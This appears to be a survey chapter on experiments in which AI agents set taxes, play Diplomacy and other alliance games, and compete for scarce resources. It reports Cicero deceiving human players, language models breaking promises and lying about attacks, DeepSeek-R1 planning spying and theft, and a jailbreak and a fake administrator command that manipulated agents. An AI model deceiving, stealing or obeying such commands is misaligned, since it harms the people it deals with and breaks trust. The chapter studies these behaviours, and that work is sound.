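Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2020), in *The AI Economist*, added a government. Four workers collect wood and stone, and use one unit of each to build a house. Each house earns its builder 11.3 to 22.2 coins, depending on skill. Workers can also sell materials to each other for coins. A worker's reward falls with effort and rises with coins, though each extra coin adds less than the one before.

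This economy had more built into it than Fruit Market did. Coins had value from the start, and a central market matched buyers with sellers wherever they stood, so prices could not differ from place to place, as Johanson and colleagues point out. All the workers also shared one neural network, so a discovery by one was immediately available to the rest. They still learned to divide up the labour. Low-skilled workers gathered materials and sold them, while the most skilled worker bought materials and built houses.

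The government is another reinforcement-learning agent, which the researchers call the planner. A game has ten tax periods. At the start of each one, the planner chooses a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and at the end the game divides the revenue equally among the workers. The planner owns nothing, but it has more power than any worker because it decides how much of their income all of them keep. Its goal is to maximise:

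equality × productivity

Productivity is the total number of coins. Equality is 1 − Gini × N/(N − 1), where N is the number of workers. The factor N/(N − 1) is needed because the Gini coefficient of four workers cannot exceed 0.75, even if one of them owns everything. Suppose an economy produces 1,000 coins with equality of 0.5, for a score of 500. A tax that raises equality to 0.6 but cuts production to 900 coins would raise the score to 540.

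The workers learn to do as well as they can under the current taxes, while the planner learns which taxes lead to good results once the workers have adapted. Each side keeps changing the other's problem, which makes learning unstable. A planner that starts with random high taxes may teach workers that working isn't worth the effort. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without taxes first. They then added the planner, gradually raised the cap on its tax rates from 10% to 100%, and rewarded it for continuing to explore.

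They compared the planner with no taxes, with US federal rates, and with a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

This gives the best tax rate τ at income z. G(z) is the weight that the government gives to people earning more than z, and a(z) compares how many people earn about z with how many earn more. The elasticity e(z) measures how strongly people's incomes respond to taxes. If G is 0.4 and a is 2, the tax rate is 26% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% at an elasticity of 3.

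In the 2020 experiments, the planner scored 16% higher than the Saez formula. Compared with no taxes, it raised equality by 47% and lowered productivity by 11%. Its advantage over the formula was smaller in *The AI Economist*, the journal version that Zheng, Trott and colleagues published in 2022, at about 12% with four workers and 8.6% with ten. The advantage probably shrank partly because the later experiments searched for the elasticity value that made the formula perform best, while the 2020 experiments had estimated it from the workers' behaviour.

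The search also revealed a weakness in the formula, which worked best with an elasticity of about 3, although a standard estimate was about 0.87. The formula assumes that one person's response to a tax does not affect anyone else. But in the game, a higher tax on the second-highest bracket led the most skilled worker to buy fewer materials. This reduced the income of the two least skilled workers, who earned far too little to pay that rate.

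The workers also learned to avoid tax by changing when they earned their income, though they could not hide it. If the tax is 40% on the first 100 coins in a period and 10% on anything above that, a worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 80 coins in total, while a worker who earns 200 coins in one period and nothing in the other pays only 50. High earners learned to alternate in this way under the planner's taxes and the Saez taxes, both of which had lower rates on some higher incomes. They did not do it under the US federal rates, which rise with income and so reward a steady income. The planner's taxes still outperformed the other tax systems.

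Since 2025, researchers have rebuilt this two-level design with language models. In *LLM Economist*, Karten, Li and colleagues (2025) simulate 100 workers with skills drawn from US census data and personas such as an entrepreneur who dislikes taxes. The workers choose only how many hours to work; they no longer gather, build or trade. Another language model sets the taxes, and in one version the workers can vote to replace it. Welfare reached 90% of the best achievable level when tax years lasted 128 steps, but less than 65% when they lasted 16 steps or fewer. *TaxAgent* (2025) also simulates how people respond to changing tax rates with language-model agents. *EconGym* (2025) is a testbed for a wider range of economic tasks, and *Deep mechanism design* discusses planners that use taxes or penalties to help people share a common resource.

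### People under the AI's taxes

Zheng and colleagues also tested their taxes on people in 2020, recruiting participants in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under each of the four tax systems, in random order. Participants received $5 plus a performance bonus of up to $10, and earned $11.26 on average for about half an hour.

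The game differed from the one the agents had played. The researchers switched off trading because they could not find an easy enough interface for it. Building was the only action that took effort. The planner's tax schedule was fixed, with no further training. People produced less than the agents had, so the researchers divided the income limits of the tax brackets by three.

The researchers ran two batches of games and excluded those with very low production, which often involved connection problems or inactive players. In the first batch, with 58 people and 51 usable games, the AI's taxes did about as well as the Saez taxes, the best alternative, on equality times productivity, the goal the planner had trained for. They were significantly better only than having no taxes. In the second, with 60 usable games, they did significantly better than all three alternatives on a different measure,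 which gives more weight to the welfare of poorer players. The result is encouraging for a tax schedule designed without any data about people, but it comes from a small game and doesn't test whether AI agents can outcompete people.

Some participants also blocked others from reaching wood and stone, or trapped them in corners, which the trained agents had not done. The game had no weapons and no rule for stealing, but people could still use force because players could not walk through each other or through another player's house. Zheng and colleagues suggest that participants did this partly because they could not trade. An agent that can buy materials from its neighbours or sell to them has less reason to shut them out, and building houses as barriers wastes time. They also suspect that people intuitively expect blocking to work. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because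 the trained agents could trade. Training agents in the version without trade would be a simple way to check.

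## Alliances, betrayal and taking by force in games with people, 2022 to 2025

The people who played under the AI Economist's taxes interacted only with each other. In Diplomacy and the Junior High Game, people and agents played together, and both needed allies to do well.

Diplomacy is a board game for seven players, each of whom commands a European power just before the First World War. They fight over 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. A player can maintain one army or fleet for each centre they hold, so centres are both wealth and power. Once the neutral centres are taken, a player can gain one only by taking it from someone else.

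Each turn, players negotiate privately in pairs, and then everyone submits orders at the same time. All units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended territory usually needs support from a second unit, which may belong to another player. Players therefore need allies, but no rule enforces their agreements. For example, Germany might move its army out of Munich because France has promised to stay away, and France might then move in. Germany's only recourse is to fight back or persuade other players to help.

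### How Cicero planned and talked

Meta built Cicero to play Diplomacy with people in ordinary English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, explain why they could not simply train it against copies of itself. An earlier agent trained that way was superhuman in two-player versions of the game, but did poorly in games with several people because its play did not fit what human allies expected. Cicero therefore combines a planning component with a dialogue model, a fairly small language model that Meta trained further on messages from 40,408 games between people. It works as follows:

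1. Cicero predicts what every player will do, using the board and its own conversations with them.
2. It chooses the orders that should do best against those predictions.
3. It gives the dialogue model an "intent", which consists of the orders it plans for itself and the orders it wants the recipient to give. It picks the recipient's orders from those the recipient seems likely to agree to.
4. The dialogue model writes messages to match the intent. Filters discard messages that look nonsensical, contradict the plan or would weaken Cicero's position.
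5. Cicero plans again after every message it sends or receives, and plays its latest plan when the turn ends.

The predictions assume that people want to win but also have habits. Cicero starts with τ(a), the probability that a model trained to imitate people gives to an action a, and adjusts it for the action's value:

p(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

Q(a) is the action's value to the player, and a higher λ keeps the prediction closer to how people usually play. Suppose the imitation model gives England a 20% chance of attacking and an 80% chance of holding still, and the value of attacking is 0.1 higher. The predicted chance of an attack is 22% if λ is 1, 40% if λ is 0.1, and almost 100% if λ is 0.01. Cicero repeats the calculation many times because the value of each action depends on what the other players do. A promise from England changes τ and so affects the prediction, but Cicero still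 expects England to break the promise if it would gain enough by doing so.

Cicero used a similar rule to choose its own orders, but with a smaller λ, so its conversations constrained its own orders less than they constrained its predictions of other players' orders.

Between August and October 2022, Cicero played 40 games against 82 people in an online league with five-minute negotiation periods. It scored an average of 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%. An even split among seven players would give each 14.3%. Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game, and second among the 19 who had played at least five games.

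The league told users on its website that it had taken part in AI research, but Meta did not tell the participants that they were playing an agent until the study was over. One person mentioned suspecting this in a chat after a game. Bakhtin and colleagues think the time pressure helped hide Cicero's mistakes, since people in a hurry make similar ones.

### Did Cicero deceive people?

Bakhtin and colleagues described Cicero as "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners", and Meta AI presented honesty as one of Cicero's strengths. The claim rests on Cicero's design. Its dialogue model received the orders Cicero actually planned to give that turn, so a message about those orders should have been true when Cicero sent it.

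Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, read transcripts of the games and concluded that Cicero was an expert liar. They define deception as systematically causing false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth, so an agent can deceive without having beliefs or desires. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to trick England. It promised to protect England if anyone invaded the North Sea, and once England was convinced, it told Germany that they could attack. In another game, it played Austria and attacked Russia, a human player, despite their non-aggression agreement. After a ten-minute technical failure, someone asked Cicero where it had been, and it replied that it was on the phone with its girlfriend.

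Park and colleagues published a journal version in 2024, which still accused Cicero of deception, according to Live Science's *'Master of deception'*. The North Sea case is their strongest example, because Cicero had planned the attack before it reassured England and so cannot simply have changed its plan afterwards. However, Park and colleagues selected their examples and did not calculate a rate, so they establish that Cicero sometimes deceived people, but not how often or whether people did so more.

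Both accounts could be true, because Cicero's design tied only some of its messages to its plans:

- The planner supplied Cicero's orders for the current turn, but predictions for later turns came from a model that imitated people. A promise about next year therefore had no real plan behind it.
- One filter removed messages that would help an opponent, including warnings of an attack. Cicero could mislead a victim by leaving things out even if everything it said was true.
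- The filter against messages that contradicted the plan caught only 65% of them in a test.
- Intents contained nothing except moves, so they could not keep Cicero honest about anything else, such as girlfriends.

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, tried to measure how often Cicero and people broke their word. They ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the remaining places. This time the people knew they would face an agent, but not which players it controlled. They marked every message they sent as truthful, a lie or neutral, marked every message they received as a suspected lie or not, and entered their planned orders before each round of talks.

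A program translated messages into moves and compared them with the final orders. It flagged a broken commitment when a player agreed to a move but didn't make it. It counted persuasion as successful when the recipient made a suggested move they had not originally planned.

| Sender and recipient | Messages flagged as broken commitments | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
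| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.8% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.6% | 7.0% |

Cicero broke fewer commitments than people did, but the measure is rough. In a manual check, only about half of the flagged messages turned out to be broken commitments. The program that flagged them also missed promises of a general alliance and deceptions that developed over a long conversation. The results are decent evidence that Cicero usually did what it had just said it would do, but they provide little evidence about schemes like the one in the North Sea.

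People mistakenly suspected Cicero of lying more than they suspected each other. They thought that 14.4% of Cicero's messages were lies, but only 7.1% of messages from other people. They recognised just five of the 45 lies that people admitted telling each other. People admitted telling Cicero 273 lies, about 5% of the messages they sent it, compared with 2% of those they sent to people. Wongkamjan and colleagues suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they thought it did not hold grudges. They may have been right, since Cicero did not consider how a conversation would affect a relationship over the rest of the game.

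Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 99 of the 168 places, so it would have won about 14 games if every place had been equally likely to win. With each of the seven powers, it ended with more supply centres on average than people playing that power.

Cicero's advantage seems to have come mainly from its moves. Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games among copies of Cicero, in which three copies could send messages and four could not. Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres, while sending messages about moves instead of random old messages added about 0.2, too little to distinguish from chance. No people played, so the games don't show how a person would react to an ally who sends random messages.

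### Language models play Diplomacy

Cicero needed special training, but by 2025 ordinary language models could play complete games without it. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) had each model play France in 20 games with no human players, while a smaller language model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers. OpenAI's o3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did best.

Duffy and colleagues also studied the promises of four models in eight games each. They used another language model to identify France's promises and check them against its next orders. The share of broken promises ranged from 35% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51% for Kimi K2. The models were most likely to keep promises to stay out of each other's way, breaking 10% to 30% of them. They broke 60% to 78% of promises to support another player's units or join an attack.

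Duffy and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign that the models understood which promises would limit them most. A simpler explanation is that a model can often stay neutral by doing nothing, but must write exactly the right order to support an ally. The game rejected 6% to 14% of the models' orders as invalid, and a failure to act counted as a broken promise, so some of these betrayals were probably blunders. The models' rates also can't be compared with Cicero's to judge which was more honest, because they are shares of promises, while Cicero's are shares of all messages. Language models running rival businesses have since broken price agreements, which take less skill to keep.

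The prompt had a large effect on aggression. Under the original instructions, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 59% of the time. Duffy and colleagues rewrote the prompt in stages, eventually telling models that holding still had a 0% win rate and that their units were conquistadors, and the share fell to 24%. Attacks under this prompt mostly show that a model can follow instructions. Devstral-Small, playing France, won nine games out of ten with the most aggressive prompt and three out of ten with the original.

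A power's relationships with the others also generally worsened as it gained supply centres, which fits Bostrom's warning that taking more resources can backfire among rivals of similar strength. o3 was an exception, as other players stayed friendly to it even when it had a large military. These good relations may have held it back. It scored clearly higher than Kimi K2 when nobody could send messages, by 3.1 points, but only 0.65 points higher when they could. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its allies, but a comparison of two models is limited evidence for this.

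In a separate test, the researchers made every other power consider Turkey an enemy, then told Turkey to improve its relationships using a particular method of persuasion. Appeals to reason, fairness or empathy rarely worked. Lies succeeded 11% of the time, and a fake administrator's command to obey Turkey succeeded 31% of the time. Mistral-Small played all the powers that Turkey was trying to persuade, so the experiment shows how easy one small model was to fool, not whether the same methods would work on people.

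### The Junior High Game

Diplomacy has a fixed number of supply centres, so an alliance can gain only if other players lose. In the Junior High Game, players can also make each other richer. Skaggs, Richards and colleagues designed the game to study how people and agents form groups and deal with threats (*Fostering Collective Action in Complex Societies Using Community-Based Agents*, 2024).

Each player tries to become popular. In every round, players divide their tokens between keeping them, giving them to others, and using them to take popularity from others. Each player gets twice as many tokens per round as there are players, so 16 in a game of eight. Everyone can see how popular each player is and how much players have influenced each other, but players can see individual token transfers only if they sent or received them.

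The full equations track each player's influence on every other player separately. With the settings Skaggs and colleagues used, and as long as nobody's popularity reaches zero, they add up to:

Pᵢ′ = 0.8 Pᵢ + 0.2 [0.95 kᵢPᵢ + 1.3 Σⱼ gⱼᵢPⱼ + Σⱼ cⱼtᵢⱼPᵢ − cᵢ Σⱼ tⱼᵢPⱼ]

Pᵢ is player i's current popularity and Pᵢ′ is the new value. kᵢ is the share of tokens that i keeps, gⱼᵢ is the share that player j gives to i, and tⱼᵢ is the share that j uses to take from i. The four terms in the bracket are what i gains by keeping, what others give to i, what i takes from others, and what others take from i.

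Keeping tokens also protects against attack. The number cᵢ measures how effective an attack on i is:

cᵢ = 1.6 × max(0, 1 − kᵢPᵢ / Σⱼ tⱼᵢPⱼ)

The fraction compares the strength of i's defence with the combined strength of the attacks. If the defence is at least as strong, cᵢ is 0, so i loses nothing and the attackers gain nothing.

For example, suppose A and B each have a popularity of 100 and use all their tokens in one way:

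| A's choice | B's choice | A's new popularity | B's new popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives to B | Gives to A | 106 | 106 |
| Keeps | Keeps | 99 | 99 |
| Takes from B | Gives to A | 138 | 48 |
| Takes from B | Keeps | 80 | 99 |
| Takes from B | Takes from A | 80 | 80 |

If giving and taking were the only options, this round would be a Prisoner's Dilemma. Keeping is a third option that is safe against an equally strong attacker but gives up the benefits of trade.

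Popularity is a player's wealth because it is the score. It is also power because it multiplies the effect of every token used to help or harm. If A's popularity were 200, the same attack would reduce B from 100 to 67 even if B kept everything. Two attackers with 100 each could do the same damage together, so a player can make up for low popularity by having friends. Any gain in wealth also brings power, unlike in the invented three-player game, where stealing made A richer but no more powerful.

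Skaggs and colleagues describe a game between seven experienced human players. The players began by giving tokens almost at random, but by round 9 they had split into a group of four and a group of three, and traded only within their groups. In round 13, someone in the smaller group attacked a member of the larger one. The victim and their friends retaliated, and by round 17 the smaller group was powerless. One member of the larger group then started keeping most of their own tokens, and two former allies eventually attacked that player. All seven players could have become very popular if they had kept giving tokens to each other.

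### Agents that look for a group

The agents in these experiments, called CAB agents (for "community-aware behavior"), have a human-written strategy with 90 adjustable settings. There are 30 settings each for when the agent is poor, middling or rich. In each round, an agent:

1. Works out which groups exist from the players' influence on each other.
2. Chooses the group it wants to belong to, based on things like the group's strength, its own standing in the group, and whether the members support it and each other.
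3. Keeps some tokens for defence, considers an attack, and gives the rest to members of its chosen group. An attack can be revenge, a defence of a friend, or unprovoked.

Skaggs and colleagues chose the settings by simulated evolution. They started with random settings, had the agents play each other, and built each new generation from the most successful agents, with some random changes.

They then tested the agents with 24 people in 18 eight-player games, each with two, four or six agents. Participants knew that about half of the players they met would be agents, but not which ones, and earned money in proportion to their final popularity.

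People ended slightly more popular on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, they more often finished either very popular or very unpopular, while agents tended to finish in the middle. People and agents also used their tokens differently, especially when they were poor (below 75% of average popularity) or rich (above 125%):

| Player | Keep | Take | Give |
|---|---|---|---|
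| Agents overall | 37% | 0.1% | 63% |
| Agents when poor | 63% | 0.4% | 36% |
| Agents when rich | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| People overall | 16% | 8% | 76% |
| People when poor | 24% | 12% | 64% |
| People when rich | 12% | 7% | 81% |

People gave more than the agents, but they also attacked much more often. Poor agents mostly protected what they had, while poor people spent twice as much of their allocation as poor agents did on giving and attacking combined. Games with more agents tended to have higher average popularity and less inequality, which fits the agents' lower rate of attack, since attacks destroy popularity and widen the gaps between players.

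The agents made friends easily but were bad at defending them. In one game, a person attacked another person, who was friends with a third person and an agent. The third person retaliated, but the agent did nothing. In the same game, two agents had a close alliance with a person who occasionally attacked others. They gave their ally less after these attacks, but did not respond to the threat that the ally's growing strength posed to them.

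### Two thieves against eight agents

Skaggs and colleagues tested this weakness, without human players, using programs called Conspiring Autonomous Thieves. Two thieves recognise each other by keeping all their tokens in the first round. They then attack the weakest other player with enough tokens to reduce that player's popularity to zero, and move on to the next. The designers programmed this coercion, so the test does not show that agents would learn to form such a gang.

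The thieves beat eight agents with evolved settings, averaging a popularity of 147 after 30 rounds to the agents' 16. When the researchers included thieves in the agents' training, the agents learned to keep all their tokens. This protected each agent and raised their average to 72, but they gave up trade.

The strategy did much better with settings that the researchers wrote by hand. Agents with these settings retaliated whenever someone attacked a friend, and they reached an average of 262 and left the thieves with 13. But when the researchers evolved the agents further from these settings, the agents lost the ability to defend each other, whether or not thieves were present in training. Evolution selected for individual success, which pushed agents away from attacking anyone. An agent can spend its tokens on trade if it leaves the fighting to its friends, but the thieves win if all the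 agents do this.

Trained agents did not solve this social dilemma about punishment, even though a solution was possible in their settings. A later study added formal institutions to the game.

### Agents fitted to human play

The evolved agents were successful but did not play much like people. In *Modeling Human Behavior in a Strategic Network Game with Complex Group Dynamics* (2026, first posted in 2025), Skaggs and Crandall tried to make agents that do. They compared the group-based strategy with a version of tit for tat, and fitted each to records of human games in two ways. One used a single set of settings that matched the average person, and the other used 100 sets that together matched the variety among people.

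The group-based strategy with varied settings came closest to matching people. On eleven measures combined, including inequality, reciprocity and the use of tokens, a statistical test found no difference between societies of these agents and societies of people, but it did find differences for every other type of agent. The agents using this strategy still changed their behaviour from round to round less than people did.

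Agents fitted to the average person formed societies that were richer and more equal than human ones. They gave away most of their tokens and took few, if any. People vary more, and the attacks and hoarding by some of them make people poorer on average. A researcher who simulated an economy with copies of a typical person could therefore badly underestimate conflict. Unlike people, agents using tit for tat kept switching between two patterns of behaviour as they reacted to each other's last moves.

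Skaggs and Crandall then ran eight games, each with four of the varied agents and four people from a pool of eight experienced participants. The agents became slightly more popular than the people, perhaps because these people were unusually aggressive. The people used 15% of their tokens to take from others, while the agents used 5%. After two people attacked each other in one game, three of the agents and the other two people joined the fight on the side of the better-connected player.

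The participants had trouble identifying the agents. They knew that each game contained four, and classified 56.7% of the other players correctly. Skaggs and Crandall compare this with a chance rate of 57.1%, but that is the score for calling every other player an agent. Randomly labelling four players as agents and three as people would score about 51% on average. The participants may therefore have been slightly able to tell agents from people, although eight participants are too few to be sure.

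These agents had learned from human records, so their tendency to gang up on someone was partly copied from people. The evolved agents had no human examples and almost never attacked. Neither kind shows how a language model would behave, because language models learn about alliances and betrayals from text but usually aren't trained for the specific game they are playing.

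## Language models under scarcity, 2023 to 2026

Agents that learn by trial and error need millions of steps to learn when to trade with a rival and when to shoot one. A language model can read the rules of a game it has never played and make a sensible first move. It can also bargain in words, follow instructions about its goals, and draw on what people have written about fairness, famine and war. When food runs short, it might share because people write approvingly of sharing, or steal because starving characters in stories do.

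Researchers tested how language model agents behave under scarcity in six games between 2023 and 2026. No people competed in any of them, although two players in one study are described as human. The games partly show whether scarcity alone leads to taking and lying, or whether there must also be an instruction to compete, a rival or a threat of elimination.

### Bidding for water and sharing a lake

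*ALYMPICS* (Mao, Cai and colleagues, 2023) puts five language-model agents in a town with a drought. Each resident earns $70 to $120 a day and needs 8 to 12 units of water, 50 units in total. Every day, the residents learn how much water there is and submit sealed bids. The highest bidder gets their full requirement, then the next highest, until too little is left to meet anyone else's.

Residents aim to survive for 20 days. They start with 8 health points and can have at most 10. A day with water adds 2 points. In a run of days without water, a resident loses 1 point on the first day, 2 on the second, and so on, so a resident who never gets water dies on the fourth day.

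GPT-4 played all five residents, in ten games at each level of supply. Mao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in the published version of *ALYMPICS*, give the survival rates, which work out as follows for agents without an assigned personality:

| Daily supply | Residents who survived, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| 10 to 20 units | 18 |
| 15 to 25 units | 38 |
| 20 to 30 units | 49 |

At the lowest supply, the two poorest residents each survived only one game in ten, even though they needed the least water. A resident who earned $120 and needed 11 units survived seven in ten. The lowest winning bid rose quickly, then fell after about day 10, when fewer residents were left to bid. Residents who got water on the first day survived 40% of the time, compared with 80% for those who got it on the second. Mao and colleagues call this the winner's curse, in which the winner of an auction tends to be whoever overpaid.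 At the start, a resident loses only 1 point for a single dry day, so an expensive first bid gains very little.

Ten people also tried the game and then rated records of the agents' play. They gave the agents higher marks for long-term planning than they gave themselves (3.9 against 3.4 out of 5) and lower marks for adaptability (3.4 against 3.7). These ratings reflect people's impressions of the play and don't show who would have won.

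In the auction, GPT-4 bid more when water was scarce. Outbidding a neighbour could kill them, but bidding was residents' only way to get water. The rules did not let them steal, lend or make deals, so the auction can't show whether GPT-4 would have stolen water if it could.

GovSim, a simulation that Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, introduced a year later, gave agents a way to avoid the shortage. Five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month, they secretly choose how much to catch, see what everyone took, and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit of 100. If fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake collapses for good. The group can safely take

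f(t) = max{x : 2(h(t) − x) ≥ h(t)}

where h(t) is the current stock. This comes to half the stock, or 10 tons each when the lake is full. Five agents who keep to this limit catch 600 tons in a year, while five who empty the lake in the first month get 100.

Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models on the lake and on two mathematically identical versions, one about grazing sheep and one about polluting a river. Each model had 15 attempts to sustain the resource for 12 months. GPT-4o succeeded in 8 of them, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Smaller models usually failed in the first month.

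Groups of Llama-3-70B agents always destroyed the resource in the first month, but they shared the proceeds almost equally, so these failures do not look much like greed. Piatti and colleagues concluded that most models could not work out how their catch would affect the group later. Models did much better when the prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did. However, this prompt also told them the highest safe catch, so it helped them with the calculation as well as the moral reasoning.

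Agents also overused the resource 21% less when they could communicate, and 62% of what they wrote was negotiation. The share of runs that lasted the full year fell from 53% to 33% when an agent instructed to maximise its own profit and ignore the others' welfare joined four GPT-4o agents after three months. The catch was then shared much less equally. In one run that lasted the year, the other agents persuaded the newcomer to take less.

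*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishery with three runs per model. Large models again sustained the lake's fish stock, and small ones again failed without the extra prompt. In groups that mixed DeepSeek-V3 with the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the stronger model could lead the weaker one to behave more like it. This is encouraging for cooperation, but the result may not carry over to games with unequal rights to the resource, because every agent in the fishery has the same right to fish.

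### Competing and cooperating on an energy budget

In the fishery, agents could talk and think as much as they liked. Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, made thinking itself use up the resource that agents needed to stay in the game. An agent pays for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it generates:

C = 0.015 × T × √S

T is the number of tokens and S is the model's size in billions of parameters. An agent with a 4-billion-parameter model uses 150 units of energy to generate 5,000 tokens, and an agent with a 9-billion-parameter model uses 225. An easy job provides 200 units, so if it took 5,000 tokens, the first agent would gain 50 units and the second would lose 25.

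Five small open models each controlled one agent for up to 30 days. Every day, the agents recommended actions to each other, and then each one attempted a job, donated energy or did nothing. The jobs were exam questions worth 200, 500 or 800 units, and agents that solved the same one split the reward. An agent that ran out of energy shut down and could return only if another agent donated to it.

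The researchers told each agent to maximise its own energy in a competitive version of the game and everyone's energy in a cooperative version. In the competitive version, no agent donated. The three smallest models stayed active for all 30 days in every run, while Qwen3-8B lasted 14 days on average and Qwen3.5-9B only 5. In the cooperative version, Qwen3-8B lasted 19 days and Qwen3.5-9B lasted 10, because the smaller models kept reviving them. Gemma4-E4B spent 29% of its actions on donations and shut down at least once in two of the five runs. The donations were also inefficient. The two larger models earned at most about half the energy they used, and no agent in the cooperative version earned as much as it spent.

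Scarcity had surprisingly little effect. When Hansen and colleagues halved the number of jobs from 12 to 6 a day, the three smallest models still survived every competitive run. The researchers suggest that agents may have used less energy thinking about a shorter list, which would have made up for some of the lost opportunities. Discussion had reduced waste in the fishery, but here it used energy, and removing it helped most agents survive even though they then clashed over the same job more often (21 times per run instead of 13 in the competitive version).

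In another experiment, agents could use 10 units of energy to sabotage a job so that nobody who attempted it would be paid. Qwen3-8B did this four times across all the competitive runs, and no other agent did. Sabotage used up an agent's only action for the day, leaving it unable to earn anything that day, so a lack of sabotage is weak evidence of goodwill.

The competitive agents gave more bad advice, which did not use up an action. They more often recommended the same job to several others while leaving themselves out, which would make the others split the reward. Some also asked for donations, although their goal gave nobody else a reason to donate. Hansen and colleagues interpret this as self-serving communication. It could also be poor coordination by small models, but that alone would not explain why it was more common when agents were competing.

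### Spying, stealing and false threats

*Survival Games* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) allows theft, unlike the Energy Society, where agents could not take each other's energy by force. A robot, its owner and another resident are trapped in a town with a fixed supply of food. Each starts with 15 units and needs to eat 3 a day, one at a time. Anyone who eats less loses health and may die. Players can give food away or take it from others.

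All the players were programs, although the paper's subtitle refers to showdowns between humans and language models. In the main text, Chen and colleagues say the two "humans" followed a rule-based policy, but a table of results lists GPT-4o as the model that made their decisions. Either way, the results cannot show how people would fare against the robot or react to it.

The researchers tested five models as the robot, running each three times. Another language-model system searched the records for unethical behaviour and found an average of 4.3 violations per run for DeepSeek-R1, 0.7 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.3 for o4-mini, and none for GPT-4o or GPT-3.5-turbo. Most of R1's violations were "spying", which included watching the owner for a chance to get extra food. No robot stole anything in these runs.

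The robots also died with 8 to 12 of their 15 units of food left, after surviving for an average of 1.3 to 3.3 days. Their immediate problem was that they ate too little, so their deaths provide little evidence about how models behave when food actually runs out.

Theft appeared in a more extreme test, in which the robot started with no food, its owner had 10 units and the other resident had 100. Chen and colleagues ran the test ten times and looked only at the robot's plan for the first day. R1's plans contained 36 violations, including 17 thefts. o4-mini's contained two, both thefts, and DeepSeek-V3's contained none. When a prompt about ethics was added, no model's plans contained violations.

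The instructions made theft an obvious option, which weakens the evidence that hunger leads to theft. In the standard prompt, the researchers told the robot that avoiding death was its top priority, that the game was zero-sum, and that, morality aside, it was able to rob or steal. They also told it to be a loyal servant. R1 seems to have given more weight to survival than DeepSeek-V3 did. A jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safety training, had by far the largest effect. Four models that had committed no violations in a version with automatic feeding committed between 181 and 244 each when the researchers added a jailbreak.

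*Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which agents can, among other things, take industry from each other by force. Twenty agents, all running GPT-5 mini, have factories, green industry and armies. They are connected in a network, and each can attack a neighbour that has a smaller army. If an agent with an army of 9 attacks one with an army of 5, both lose 5, and the attacker can use its remaining 4 to take up to 4 units of industry. An agent with no industry left is out of the game.

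All the agents also depend on a shared biosphere. Factories deplete it every turn, and so do armies too large for their owner's green industry to offset. If it runs out, everyone loses. The researchers falsely told the agents that green industry could restore the biosphere, when it could only slow the damage. This is the "gaslighting" in the paper's title. The paper also studies lying by the agents, specifically whether they told their neighbours the truth about whom they would attack next.

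Bhandary and colleagues compared about 18,700 of these declarations with what the agents did on the following turn. They counted any mismatch as a lie:

- a bluff, in which an agent announces an attack and does not attack;
- a diversion, in which it names one target and attacks another;
- a backstab, in which it promises peace and then attacks.

By this measure, 44% of declarations were false when the prompt did not give agents permission to lie. The share rose to 65% when it did, mainly because diversions doubled from 17% to 34%. Backstabs made up only 0.4% to 2% of all declarations, but agents must have broken a higher share of their peace promises, since only a promise of peace can end in a backstab.

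The 44% figure probably overestimates deliberate lying. An agent might sincerely plan to attack a neighbour, then drop the plan because the neighbour has built a bigger army. Broken promises in language-model games of Diplomacy can also come from changed plans. The effect of permission is better evidence of deliberate lying, because agents with and without permission had similar reasons to change their minds. At least some of the extra mismatches were probably intentional, though agents may also have read the permission as a hint to use it.

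Bhandary and colleagues also ran the game with rule-based players, whose fixed settings determined what they produced and how readily they attacked. Some groups of these players closely matched the language models' overall resource use and attack rate. This suggests that much of the conflict would arise in the same game even if the players understood no language. But the rule-based players could not reproduce how the language models responded to changes in the prompt, and they made no declarations, so they provide no baseline for lying.

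When agents could announce their plans, the biosphere ran out in 7% of runs, down from 40%, but the share of agents that survived also fell, from 65% to 35%, and attacks rose slightly. When agents had a record of how truthful each neighbour had been, backstabs became rarer, but the overall rate of lying stayed about the same.

According to the study's abstract, agents damaged the biosphere less when they knew how much was left. The detailed results show the opposite for agents that began with a large biosphere, which preserved 73% of it without this information and only 57% with it. The detailed figures seem more reliable, and they make sense, since agents that can see plenty is left have less reason to be careful.

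### The threat of elimination

Agents in these survival games always faced the threat of dropping out or dying, so the games cannot isolate its effect. In *MemeEconomy*, Sakib, Haque and colleagues (2026) tested agents with and without this threat. Each agent invests in internet memes. In every round, it reads about a real event, picks a meme and chooses an online community to post it in. Popular posts earn karma, the game's currency. Some memes are harmful, for example because they contain slurs, make up claims about a public figure or mock someone's disability. The agents know that moderators may remove such posts, but they don't know how much karma each meme will earn or, under the standard settings, how likely removal is.

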